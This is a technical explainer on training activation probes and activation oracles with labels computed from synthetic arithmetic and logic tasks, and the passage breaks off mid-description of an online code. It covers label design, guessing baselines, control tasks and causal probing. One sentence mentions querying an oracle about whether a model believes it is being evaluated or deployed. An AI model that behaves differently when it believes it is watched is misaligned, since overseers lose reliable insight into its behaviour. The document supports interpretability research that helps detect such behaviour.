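# Training activation decoders on variables computed from synthetic tasks

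## What an activation decoder is, and what it means to take its labels from a task

An activation decoder is a model that takes another model's internal activations as input and outputs a description of what they represent, either in words or as one of a fixed set of classes. Researchers build these decoders because a language model's activations can hold information that its text leaves out, such as a half-finished calculation or a fact that its developers trained it to withhold. A decoder learns from examples labeled with the correct answers, which are hard to get for activations because nobody can look at a few thousand numbers and write down what they mean. One solution is to give the language model a synthetic task, a puzzle that a short program generates and solves, and to use the values the program computes along the way as labels.

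### Layers, positions and activations

The target model is the model whose activations the decoder takes as input. In most of this research it is a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words, single digits) and holds a vector of numbers at each token position. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes an update from the vector at a position and the vectors at earlier positions, then adds it to the vector at that position. This running vector is the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position is an activation. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) write the activations at layer ℓ as a matrix H_ℓ(x), with one row per token of the input x and one column for each of the d numbers in a vector.

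Information in a language model of this kind only flows forwards through the text, so an activation can depend on all the tokens up to and including its own position, but on none after it. The activation at the last token of a question may therefore carry traces of every number that came before. This will matter for determining whether a decoder found a sum in the activation or found the two numbers and added them.

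### Probes and language decoders

The simpler sort of decoder is the probe, a small classifier or regression that predicts one variable from activations. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, used linear probes to find out when a model works out the values in short arithmetic problems. Their probe multiplies the activation h by a matrix of trained weights W, adds a trained offset β, and picks the digit with the highest score:

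predicted value = argmax over digits of (W h + β)

They trained a separate probe for every combination of token position, layer and variable, so each probe predicts only one variable. Each was trained on 10,000 problems and tested on 2,000 more. If a probe scores well on the new problems, a single linear step can extract the variable's value from the activations at that position and layer.

The other kind of decoder is itself a language model. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) defined the task of answering open-ended questions about activations in ordinary language, and trained a decoder to do it. They put an instruction such as "Be a pirate" before a question such as "What color is the sky?" and recorded the target model's activations. A second language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, wrote questions and answers about the instruction, such as "What is the model's goal?" and "To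 sail the Seven Seas." The decoder started as a copy of the target model. Pan and colleagues inserted the recorded activations into it and fine-tuned it to produce the written answers. When given activations from the instruction itself, the decoder could read the instruction's words from the residual stream, an early example of a problem common across the field. For part of the data, they therefore supplied only the activations from the text after the instruction.

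In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) kept this design, trained on a much wider range of data, and tested the result on questions very different from those in its training. They use "activation oracle" to mean a language model fine-tuned to take activations as input and answer arbitrary questions about them. One test used models fine-tuned to play Taboo, where the model gives hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle had to name the word from such a model's activations. It was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals, even though it had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. Researchers have since asked oracles much vaguer questions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking one whether a model believes it is in evaluation or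 in deployment.

A probe must be trained separately for each property. Anthropic, which employs several of the oracle researchers, says in its summary of the work that it hopes oracles can instead serve as probes "on demand", answering questions typed in plain words. But an oracle is a large trained system with its own tendencies, and Karvonen and colleagues report that it often gives wrong answers without indicating any uncertainty.

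### Where labels come from

Each of these decoders needs labels, and the easiest source is the surrounding text. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracle partly to predict the words just before or just after the point where they took the activation. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) used a more elaborate version, in which another language model split a target model's written reasoning in two and asked a question about the second half, which the oracle had to answer from the activations of the first. Labels can also come from the system prompt or another instruction that the researcher wrote, as in LatentQA. A third source is measurement on the model. Karvonen and colleagues point to work by Li and others that trained models to describe how the output changes when an experimenter swaps out part of the activations. Finally, the label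 can come from a task, as a quantity that a program computes from the input.

### The running prompt

Take this prompt, which will recur throughout:

`a=3, b=a+4, c=b×2, c=?`

The program that wrote the prompt (the label program) chose the numbers 3, 4 and 2, computed b=7 and c=14, and stored both values alongside the text. Here b is a task variable, meaning a value that the program can compute from the input but that the input does not state. Because the digit 7 appears nowhere in the prompt, a decoder that reads the final token's activations and outputs "b is 7" cannot have copied the answer from the prompt.

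This holds only when the model has to answer immediately. If it is allowed to write out its steps, it will soon write "b=7", and any decoder can then copy the value from the text.

The label b=7 is true of the task, but the label program cannot determine whether the model represents that value. Results from Kudo and colleagues suggest that the task's values and the model's can differ widely. One of their problem types closely resembles the running prompt: `A=2+3, B=1+A; B=?`. Qwen2.5-7B solved such problems almost without error when it could write out its steps. The problem statement fixes both values, so a label program would have recorded them before the model wrote anything. Yet the best probe on any layer or position up to that point recovered A only 49.2% of the time and B 21.6%. Once the model was writing its steps, the figures rose to 100% and 94.7%. The model might have held the values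 earlier in a form that a linear probe cannot extract. The models had also seen three worked examples, so perhaps they had little need to compute anything early. Still, a decoder trained on those early activations with the program's labels would have been trained, in a large share of cases, to report values for which the activations held no clear evidence.

### Three ways to reach 14

If the target model answers the running prompt correctly, it may have computed b and used it. It may also hold b somewhere in its activations but get the answer by another route. Or it could reach 14 without computing b at all, for example by calculating 3×2 + 4×2 as 6 + 8, which never produces the value 7. The output and the label are the same in all three cases.

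Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, produced the first and the last of these in the same architecture. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch to solve chains of additions and subtractions without writing out any steps. The arithmetic was modulo 23 so that every number fit in one token. When the equations always came in the order of calculation, the model learned to solve every problem of up to five steps, and it got 99% of six-step problems right without having seen any in training.

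To see how it did this, they replaced activations from one problem with those from another. For example, `a=4+6, d=a+5, c=1+d` and `a=4+1, d=a+10, c=1+d` both give d=15, though a and the numbers differ. Swapping activations between such problems disturbed the answer in the early steps, but the effect faded once d was complete. When the swap changed d, the effect stayed strong, as one would expect if the later steps use d and no longer depend on the numbers that went into it. For the running prompt, the equivalent swap would be with `a=5, b=a+2`, which also gives b=7.

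When Lin and colleagues shuffled the order of the equations in the training data, the model learned a different method. On five-step problems in forward order, it scored 92% when no equation subtracted a variable, 20% when one did and 4% when two did. If a model works through the steps, its accuracy should barely depend on whether an equation is `b=a-3` or `b=3-a`, and this was true of the model trained on unshuffled equations. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model trained on shuffled equations was chaining the numbers. For `a=6+2, b=a-3, c=4+b` it computes something like 6+2−3+4, which works as long as no variable has a minus sign in front of it.

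Adding that chain from left to right gives partial sums of 8 and then 5, which are also the values of a and b. But a network need not add from left to right. When the equations come in reverse order, the chain is 4−3+6+2, with partial sums of 1, 7 and 9, and b=5 never appears. The same label program, run on the same problems, would therefore give labels that describe the first model well and the second one badly or only by accident. Lin and colleagues found the same weakness with subtracted variables in large models of 2024, including GPT-4o, whose accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 30% on three-step problems. They tested only the models' answers, so this isn't direct evidence of what the models represented internally.

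The classic demonstration of the middle case, in which the model holds a value that it doesn't use, comes from *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020). Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one set only on past-tense sentence pairs, so that tense could not help with the judgement, and then probed for tense. With one typical encoder the probe scored 82.8%, compared with 82.9% for the same encoder trained on an equal amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of this accuracy came from the word vectors that the encoders started with. When the encoders started from random vectors and were trained on the full, mixed-tense data, the probe's score dropped to about 61%.

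These were small networks of a type that transformers have since replaced, but the mechanism they suggest should apply more strongly to a large language model. Training on an enormous amount of earlier text might well lead such a model to add 3 and 4 whenever they appear together, even when the question doesn't require the sum.

### What a decoder learns when the model never forms b

In the first and middle cases, the activations contain information that a decoder trained on the label b=7 could find. In the middle case, though, the decoder's answer doesn't explain why the model output 14.

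The last case is a problem because training rewards any way of getting the right answer. The decoder is still trained on an activation paired with the answer 7, along with thousands of similar examples that use different numbers. If the activation carries the operands 3 and 4, the decoder can learn to add them. It will then score very well on new problems, with the same accuracy as a decoder that found a 7 in the activation. Anthropic raises this concern about its own oracles. In its example, a model has noticed several things about a user but never concluded that the user is Irish, and an oracle trained to predict demographics might draw that conclusion itself. The form of this problem that comes up most often is text inversion, in which the decoder reconstructs the nearby text from the activations (here, `a=3, b=a+4`) and reasons from that text.

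It is tempting to think that a linear probe is too simple to do such a thing. For addition it isn't, at least in principle. Suppose that one direction in the activation gives the size of the first operand, x, and another gives the size of the second, y. A probe can then set the score for each candidate digit s to

2s(x + y) − s²

which is linear in x and y and is highest when s = x + y. The probe has done the sum. Kudo and colleagues cite research that found numbers encoded linearly in just this sort of way, so the worry isn't idle, although the low scores of their own probes early in the problem suggest that the operands are not always lying side by side, ready to be added. They also kept any sum that appeared in the training problems out of the test problems. That rules out a probe that has memorised sums, but a probe that adds would pass.

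If the decoder can't work out b from the activation, it learns to guess, by favouring common values of b or relying on whatever in the prompt correlates with them. Bauer and colleagues suspect that LatentQA had this effect. They argue that the answers to its questions are often not easily retrievable from the activations, and that training on such questions may teach an oracle to make things up. Poor accuracy is easy to spot on a synthetic task, but guessing is harder to contain, because an oracle may also guess on questions where nobody has the true answer to check against.

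### Why use task labels at all

Despite these problems, task labels are worth using because the alternatives have worse problems where a program does well. A program computes an exact label, such as 7, and checking whether a decoder has output it requires no judge. When o1-preview writes that a model's goal is "to sail the Seven Seas", that is one reasonable description among many, so a person or another language model has to decide whether a decoder's answer of "to behave like a pirate" is close enough. Bauer and colleagues found such judges noisy on open-ended answers.

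A synthetic task can also supply as many examples as the experimenter needs. The LatentQA dataset has 16,732 examples, and a language model had to write each one. Lin and colleagues used a program to generate 25,000 distinct problem templates for each length from two to five steps, and could have generated more by running it longer. The experimenter also controls what varies, and can generate a hundred prompts in which b is always 7 and the operands differ, or in which the operands stay the same and b differs. Such sets can't be produced on request from a collection of natural text.

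Bauer and colleagues say they would like more tasks that resist text inversion and that an ideal oracle could plausibly solve, and they add that such tasks could also be used for training if they scale. Synthetic tasks do scale, but whether an ideal oracle could solve one depends on the target model. If the model never formed b, an ideal oracle asked for its value in the activations should reply that there isn't one, and this correct answer would be scored as wrong against the label 7. The researcher therefore has to establish which of the three cases holds before training on the label. This takes evidence that the value can be read from the activations and that changing it there changes the output as the label program predicts. A label is verified if its variable has passed both tests. The tests apply to a variable at a given layer and position in a given model, so testing on a few hundred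 or a few thousand prompts can support any number of further labels generated from the same distribution.

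## Designing the task and writing the program that computes the labels

The label program for the running prompt needs only a few lines of code. Most of the work is choosing the task and the numbers so that a decoder can't score well for the wrong reason. The design takes seven steps.

### 1. Choose a task that the model solves without writing

The target model has to answer without writing out its steps, because a decoder could copy them. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* describes a prompt for this, which shows the model ten solved examples and tells it to answer immediately with "just the number". The problems were computer-generated expressions with five to seven operations on integers from −99 to 99, and Claude Opus 4.5 got 46.8% of them right.

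However, an outside researcher can't extract activations from Claude, and the open-weight models DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B scored only 16.7% and 16.2%. Labels for the intermediate results of these expressions would mostly describe calculations that the models failed to complete. For these models, the researcher needs shorter expressions, perhaps with two operations, as in the running prompt.

A researcher can also train a small model from scratch on the task instead of using one trained on ordinary text. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes five tasks built for this. In one, the prompt lists links between items, and the model must name the item k links further on without writing down the items in between. The researcher can make k as large as the model can handle, but the results may apply less well to models trained on ordinary text.

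### 2. Sample the variables, then generate the text

The program should draw the hidden quantities first and write the prompt from them. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) did this for school-style word problems in *Physics of Language Models*, an earlier part of the same series. Their program first chooses the quantities, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom. For each quantity, it chooses up to four things that the quantity depends on, one of which can be a random number. It then writes one English sentence per quantity, shuffles the sentences and chooses a question.

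Because the program samples the dependency graph before generating the text, it has the value of every quantity and can also label each quantity's dependencies and whether the answer requires it. Extracting these labels from finished text would require a parser, which would make mistakes. Sampling first also lets the program draw b directly and choose operands to fit, which matters for the guessing baseline below.

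### 3. Record a value at every token position

Because activations carry nothing from later tokens, the label b=7 is wrong anywhere before the text fixes b. The program stores "not yet determined" at those positions. For the running prompt, the labels change as follows:

| Text so far | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a=` | not yet | not yet | not yet |
| `a=3` | 3 | not yet | not yet |
| `a=3, b=a+` | 3 | not yet | not yet |
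| `a=3, b=a+4` | 3 | 7 | not yet |
| `a=3, b=a+4, c=b×2` | 3 | 7 | 14 |

If each character is a token and spaces don't count, the full prompt has 19 tokens, and c is undetermined for the first 14. A decoder that always answers "not yet determined" would be correct for c at 74% of positions, so researchers should score the last five positions separately.

The position just before the 4 provides a useful check. If the program draws the added number uniformly from 1 to 9, b is equally likely to be any of nine values at that position, so no decoder can beat 11.1% accuracy except by luck. A higher score means that information is leaking in, perhaps because the labels are misaligned with the positions.

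Ye and colleagues use "not yet" differently. Their label gives a quantity's value, from 0 to 22, or 23 if the model's written solution hasn't reached that quantity, even when the problem statement already determines it. This is a reasonable test of whether a model tracks its progress. But the label wouldn't serve as a task variable here, because every value it gives has already appeared in the written solution.

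### 4. Break the correlations

A decoder can score well by reading something that is only correlated with the variable, such as position. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained small networks to read a series of demonstration tokens and then produce the same number of response tokens. No number appears in the text, but the count exactly matches the position of the last demonstration token. In a second version of the task, each token in the first part had a 0.2 chance of being a "void" token that the network should ignore. Some transformers relied partly on position unless they were trained on this version. Even in this version, there is on average one void token for every four real ones, so a longer sequence still suggests a higher count.

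A model can also guess the answer from a query's wording. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, discuss queries such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model is supposed to recall the year and then the host, but it may have seen her name near "United States" often enough to answer without recalling the year. They therefore excluded queries whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

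Removing shortcuts can also leave a task that the model can't do. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts, which rules out memorized answers. Without writing out their reasoning, the models could combine an invented fact with a real one, but failed to combine two invented facts. A researcher should therefore repeat the accuracy check from step 1 after removing the shortcuts.

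The final answer is easy to overlook as a source of leaks. In *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), a small GPT-2 model sees six tokens, t0 to t5, and decides whether this expression is true:

((t2 ≠ t4) and (t0 ≠ t5)) or (t1 = t3)

Intermediate variables such as t1 = t3 are true about half the time in the dataset, but a decoder can still score well on them by finding only the model's final answer. Suppose that all three comparisons are balanced and independent. The answer is then always true when t1 = t3, and true a quarter of the time otherwise. A decoder that reported the answer as the value of t1 = t3 would be right 87.5% of the time. If it reported the answer as the value of either of the other comparisons, it would be right 62.5% of the time. One remedy is to use only prompts whose answer is true, and to balance t1 = t3 among those.

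### The guessing baseline

For arithmetic, it's worth calculating what a decoder could score without activations. If b = a + n, where a and the added number n each run from 1 to 9, nine of the 81 possible pairs give b=10, six give b=7 and only one gives b=2. A decoder that always guesses 10 scores 9/81, or 11.1%.

Drawing b evenly from its 17 possible values and then choosing a random pair that adds up to it means that every constant guess scores 1/17, or 5.9%, but it also makes the operands more informative about b. The pair 1+1 used to make up one prompt in 81 and now makes up one in 17, because no other pair gives b=2. A decoder that has recovered only a can guess 2 when a=1 and 18 when a=9, and can make similar guesses for the values in between. Its best score rises from 11.1% to 25.7%.

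| How the program samples | Best constant guess | Best guess from a alone | Best guess from n alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and n evenly from 1–9 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| b evenly from 2–18, then a random pair | 5.9% | 25.7% | 25.7% |
| a evenly from 1–9, b evenly from 10–18, n = b − a | 11.1% | 11.1% | 21.0% |
| a and n evenly from 0–22, b = a + n modulo 23 | 4.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |

Drawing a and b independently solves the problem for a but creates it for n, because n=17 then occurs only with b=18. Arithmetic modulo 23, in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 22, solves it for both. But a pretrained language model might not be able to do modular addition without writing out the steps, so this option mainly suits models trained from scratch.

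Modular arithmetic doesn't guarantee balanced labels. When Ye and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a modulo-5 version of their problems, always guessing 0 would have scored about 32%, compared with 20% if the five possible answers were equally common. Multiplication is probably responsible, since a product is 0 whenever either factor is, which happens for 9 of the 25 possible pairs.

With ordinary addition, I expect most researchers would do better with the first row of the table than the second. The constant guess looks worse there, but the operands reveal less about the label.

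 Whichever scheme the program uses, an accuracy figure needs these baselines beside it, calculated on the actual test prompts.

### 5. Choose the encoding

One hidden quantity can have several correct labels. The program can store b=12 as a whole number or as the digits 1 and 2. It can label a piece on a game board as black or white, or as "mine" or "theirs" relative to the player to move. A linear probe may find one version and miss another, so the program should store them all. A researcher who tries several versions should pick the best on one set of prompts and report its accuracy on another.

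Choosing a variable means guessing how the model does the task. Grant and colleagues wrote three programs for their counting task. After five demonstration tokens and two responses, the first program holds a single count, which rose to 5 and has fallen to 3. The second holds two counts, 5 and 2. The third keeps no running total and instead recomputes it at each step, adding +1 for every demonstration token and −1 for every response. All three produce the same output. The recurrent networks in the study, which carry a single state from token to token, matched the first program, whereas the small transformers mostly recomputed the total as in the third. For those transformers, the first program's labels would have been correct values of a count that the model didn't carry forward.

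### 6. Generate paired inputs

Intervention tests need pairs of prompts that differ in one variable. In the running prompt, b can't change unless a number in the text also changes, so the program should generate several kinds of pairs. Starting from `a=3, b=a+4`, it can change b to 9 by changing either the added number n to 6 or a to 5. It can also change both a and n, giving `a=5, b=a+2`, which leaves b at 7. A decoder that follows only one operand will fail on some of these pairs.

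Changes to wording should also be made one at a time. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) uses 32 dataset variants across four tasks, each changing the complexity, syntax or subject matter while the rest stays fixed. It treats word order and active or passive voice as separate changes, and never compares a word-order variant with a voice variant.

Keeping the end of the prompt identical while b varies also helps. Bauer and colleagues' benchmark includes such a test, in which the oracle receives activations from the same tokens in different contexts and should give different answers. The ending `c=b×2, c=?` would work for a probe but may be too short for an oracle, since their benchmark supplies activations from at least 20 tokens by default.

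*Bucketing the Good Apples* keeps a pair of prompts only if the model answers both correctly. Otherwise, an intervention might fail only because the model couldn't do the problem. This filter probably removes more hard sums than easy ones, so the researcher has to recalculate the guessing baseline afterwards.

### 7. Hold out values, wordings and operations

With only 81 operand pairs, a random split of the prompts would put the same sums in training and testing. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) offers a way to judge how many cases are enough. To reach accuracy p on balanced yes/no labels that follow no pattern, a probe has to store about 1 − h₂(p) bits per label, where h₂(p) is the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability p. At 90% accuracy this is 0.53 bits per label. Any probe can store the 43 bits needed for 81 labels, but a million labels need about 530,000 bits,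 and a probe with 4,096 sixteen-bit weights can store at most 65,536. Even with a large dataset, though, the probe could learn to add operands encoded in the activations instead of reading a sum the model has already computed.

Held-out values help catch memorization. Grant and colleagues trained their networks on quantities from 1 to 20 but left out 4, 9, 14 and 17. A decoder can be tested the same way if it can output values absent from its training labels. A probe with one class per number can't, so it needs held-out operand pairs instead.

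To split problems by wording and structure, Ye and colleagues reduced each solution to a template by replacing its numbers with 0 and standardizing its names. They then hashed each template to a number and took the remainder modulo 23. Templates with remainders below 17 went to training and the rest to testing, so no template could end up in both. They also tested on problems longer than any in training, and on problems where the program had drawn a new question after writing the text.

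Holding out a whole operation is a harder test. Suppose a decoder trains only on additions and then receives activations from `a=9, b=a-4`. If it learned to add the operands, it will answer 13. If it reads the value of `b`, and the target model stores sums and differences in the same form, it will answer 5.

### Latent Causal Probing

*Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) formalizes this kind of design by using a structural causal model to describe how the data are generated. The model is a diagram whose arrows show which variables may influence which. In the running prompt, the program samples a, n and the multiplier, which all appear in the text. The variable b is latent, meaning it helps explain the text but never appears in it. A label is the value of a latent variable v for a text x under a causal model M, written v_M(x).

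The 2024 study uses a setting from Jin and Rinard's earlier paper, *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023), which trained a transformer on short programs that steer a robot around a grid. Each training text gives the first grid, the final grid and the program, but none of the grids in between. In the 2024 study, the 350-million-parameter model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of unseen tasks. The labels described the robot's state after each action: its position, its direction and whether it faced a rock.

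Jin and Rinard tested how much of a probe's accuracy came from the language model by keeping the activations and recomputing the labels under different rules. In the new rules, `turn_right` turns the robot left, `turn_left` moves it forward and `move` turns it right. They then trained a new probe to predict these labels from the same activations, which came from a language model that had never learned the new rules.

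Write acc(X, Y) for a probe's accuracy when the language model trained on rules X and the labels follow rules Y. The quantity of interest is acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M), the accuracy that would disappear if the language model had learned from different rules. Measuring it directly requires training a second language model. But if acc(M, M′) is at least as high as acc(M′, M), then

acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M) ≥ acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′)

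and the right-hand side requires only a second probe. Jin and Rinard call M′ a valid baseline if it meets this condition and if acc(M′, M′) ≥ acc(M, M), which ensures that the alternative rules are no harder. They argue that their permuted rules qualify by symmetry.

The paper also separates "bound" labels, which the training data determine, from "free" labels, which they don't. States after six to ten actions are bound because they appeared in training as final grids. (The paper gives the training programs' lengths as 6 to 10 in one place and 5 to 9 in another.) Earlier and later states are free because other rules could explain the same data. For instance, the data would also fit a rule in which `put_marker` sends the robot somewhere random and the next `turn_right` brings it back.

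These are the approximate results for probes trained and tested on the same kind of state:

| States | Probe | Accuracy | Accuracy minus that under the wrong rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound | one hidden layer | 48% | 12 points |
| Bound | two hidden layers | 51% | 15 points |
| Free | one hidden layer | 52% | 4 points |
| Free | two hidden layers | 58% | 7 points |

Probes were more accurate for the free states, but the language model contributed less to that accuracy. A probe with two hidden layers could reach about 51% accuracy for the free states even under rules that the language model had never encountered.

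The choice of M′ strongly affects the result. When Jin and Rinard only swapped left and right turns, the difference fell to around zero, because the robot's path was usually a mirror image and the labels were very similar. They argue that one positive result from a valid baseline is enough and that a null result doesn't count against the hypothesis. That follows from the inequality, but it also lets researchers try baselines until one gives a positive result, so it would be better to choose M′ in advance.

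An informal version works for the running prompt. The researcher trains a second probe to predict a − n, which has 17 possible values and the same 11.1% guessing baseline as a + n. A probe that combines the operands itself can subtract as easily as it can add, so similar accuracy on both would suggest that the probe is doing the arithmetic. The formal guarantee doesn't carry over, because nobody knows how a pretrained model would behave if plus signs had always meant minus.

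### Errors that later tests cannot repair

If each of two variables determines the other on every prompt, no probe or intervention on those prompts can tell them apart. For example, if the program always doubles b to get c, then b and c carry the same information. Suppose a researcher takes activations from a prompt with b=9, inserts them into the running prompt, and the model answers 18. The activations may have carried b=9, which the model then doubled, or they may have carried the finished answer. More prompts of the same kind would give the same ambiguous result. If the first prompt triples b instead, the model should answer 18 if the activations carried b and 27 if they carried the finished answer.

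A leak in the text is just as damaging. Jin and Rinard found one in their own earlier design, where the prompt gave the language model the true final grid while the probe's labels followed the altered rules. The activations could therefore carry information about the true rules that came from the prompt and not from training. They had to build new data with random programs and replace the final grid with a copy of the initial one.

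Once a decoder has trained on a case, that case can no longer be used as a held-out test. If the training data included every operation, the researcher has to remove one and train the decoder again to test it on an operation it hasn't seen.

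## Testing whether the variable can be read from the activations

Once the prompts and labels are ready, the researcher can test whether b is readable from the target model's activations, usually with a probe. Probes are easy to train, but a probe can predict b perfectly even if the model never adds 3 and 4, so the controls need more care than the training.

### Training the probes

The standard procedure is to train one probe per position, layer and variable, as Kudo and colleagues do. In the running prompt, b gets its value at the ninth of the 19 tokens, so it has a value at 11 positions. A 32-layer model therefore needs 352 probes for b. The researcher runs the model on every prompt and saves the activations at all 352 sites. The researcher then fits a probe at each site on the training prompts, without changing the model's weights, and scores it on the test prompts.

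With so many probes, the best score will partly reflect luck. If guessing scores 11.1% on average and there are 2,000 test prompts, the luckiest of 352 useless probes would score about 13%. The researcher should therefore choose the site using separate prompts, as with the encoding. The interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also asks researchers to report the trend across layers, not just the peak.

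A probe can treat b as a number instead of a class. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) describes fitting a linear regression at each layer, with weights β that minimize ‖Y − Xβ‖², where X has one row of activations per prompt and Y holds the labels. The study had 4,500 training prompts and 4,096 numbers in each activation. With nearly as many weights as prompts, a regression on random labels would typically explain about 91% of the variance in its training data (4,096/4,500), so only the score on the 500 held-out prompts is informative. The study also trained control probes on shuffled labels.

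Some positions have to be left out because the token reveals the label. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) points out that a probe for a digit of a sum learns nothing useful from a token that already contains the digit. Tokens that merge several digits are also a problem, because if `14` is one token, its single activation would carry both the label 1 and the label 4. The study used the answer positions only for probes that predict carries, because the written digit is not the label for those probes.

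### A probe that does the sum itself

A linear probe can add operands that the activation holds separately, so it can predict a sum accurately even if the model hasn't computed it. In the running prompt, the model would only have to copy the 3 to the position of the 4 for a regression with a weight of 1 on each operand to output 7. Kudo and colleagues take high accuracy as a sign that the model has already computed the value at that site, which is too lenient a criterion for sums.

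The probe's weights can't be used to tell whether the model has computed the sum b = a + n. In a least-squares regression, the fitted weights depend linearly on the labels, so the weights for b always equal the weights for a plus the weights for n.

It is more useful to check what else a regression can predict at the same site. The table gives R², the share of variance that the best linear prediction explains, assuming the program draws a and n independently and uniformly from 1 to 9.

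| What the activation holds | b | a | a − n |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and n separately | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| only b | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| a, n and b | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the activation contains only b, the best estimate of a is half of b, and a linear probe can't predict a − n at all. That pattern would show that the model had combined the operands. But a transformer adds to its residual stream and doesn't need to erase the operands, so the third row is quite likely, and its scores are the same as the first row's. To tell those two cases apart, the researcher has to replace part of the activation and see how the output changes.

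Jin and Rinard designed their test with altered rules to address a similar worry, that the activations might hold only a record of the program's tokens, which the probe learns to interpret one by one. They call this the syntactic record hypothesis.

### Baselines without the trained model

One baseline is to train the same kind of probe on the operands alone. A linear regression on a and n predicts b perfectly, so a perfect score from the activations doesn't show that the model computed b.

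A linear regression can't multiply its inputs together, but it can still predict the result c = (a + n) × k well. If k also varies evenly from 1 to 9, a regression on a, n and k explains 92% of the variance in c, so an R² of 0.9 from the activations would be worse than this baseline.

*Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) uses a task whose variables are harder to predict from the operands. A small transformer receives N, B and D and has to output ⌊N/B^D⌋ mod B, which is one digit of N written in base B. With N=347, B=10 and D=1, the quotient is 34.7, which rounds down to 34, and 34 mod 10 is 4. A linear regression on the three inputs reached an R² of only 0.25 for B^D, 0.50 for the quotient and 0.33 for the answer. Probes on the activations did much better, so the network had made these quantities easier to read from its activations than from the input.

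A bag-of-words probe receives the tokens without their order. The prompts `a=3, b=a+4, c=b×2` and `a=2, b=a+3, c=b×4` contain the same tokens, but b is 7 in one and 5 in the other. From the digits 2, 3 and 4 alone, b could be 5, 6 or 7, so a good enough bag-of-words probe would be right a third of the time, well above 11.1%. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect benchmark questions that leaked into a model's training data, requires a stricter comparison, with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences in the text.

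The researcher should also probe an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. Random layers still mix the tokens and pass information along, and *Represented Is Not Computed* reports that the intermediate values were substantially readable before training. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, tested an intermediate case by keeping the trained word vectors of ELMo, an older language model, and replacing all the weights above them with random matrices. A probe for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, scored 95.7% on the first layer of this network and 97.8% on the same layer of the trained one, so training the upper weights added only 2.1 points.

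### Control tasks and selectivity

A large probe can also score well by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with a control task that has random labels. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word the same random tag in every sentence. They argued that a probe could learn these tags only by memorizing them word by word. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

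On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so it could have reached its accuracy on the real tags largely by memorizing. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, didn't reliably help.

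For the running prompt, the researcher can shuffle the sums among the 81 operand pairs. The pair 3+4 might then always have the label 12, and 4+3 the label 5. Suppose a linear probe scores 98% on b and 35% on the shuffled sums, while a larger probe scores 99% and 96%. Their selectivities are 63 and 3 points, so the researcher should prefer the linear probe. The test prompts have to reuse operand pairs from training, with different multipliers, because a probe can't predict the random label of a new pair.

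Some studies shuffle labels between whole prompts instead. *Refit the Probe* (2026) does this for tasks in which a network tracks a changing state. It gives each sequence the full series of labels from another sequence, so any pattern tied to position survives. In the hardest task, the control probes averaged between 17.5% and 17.9%, against a baseline of 17.7%, while the real probe on the transformer scored 93.8%. This control is good for detecting leaks through position but poor for detecting memorization, since a probe of any size will fail to predict another prompt's labels on new data.

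Control tasks have drawn objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) notes that the best possible model for Hewitt and Liang's control is a pure memorizer, which makes the control quite unlike a language task. In real text, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether the probe alone is responsible for learning random tags. Its method gets labels by prompting the language model instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective in the study, although another test had suggested the opposite.

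Selectivity has a more basic limitation for arithmetic. Adding two operands requires no memorization, so a linear probe that does the addition itself will have high selectivity even if the model never computed the sum.

### Description length

Voita and Titov replaced accuracy with a measure of how much work the probe needs to reach it. They imagine a sender who has the activations and the labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender transmits the labels in as few bits as possible, using a probe to predict them. A label that the probe gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, so a label predicted at 50% takes one bit and one predicted at 99% takes about 0.01.

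The easier of their two versions is the online code. With 10,000 prompts and 17 possible values of b, it works like this:

1. The sender transmits the first 10 labels without a probe, at log₂ 17 = 4.09 bits each.
2. Both sides train the same probe on those 10 labels, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the next 10.
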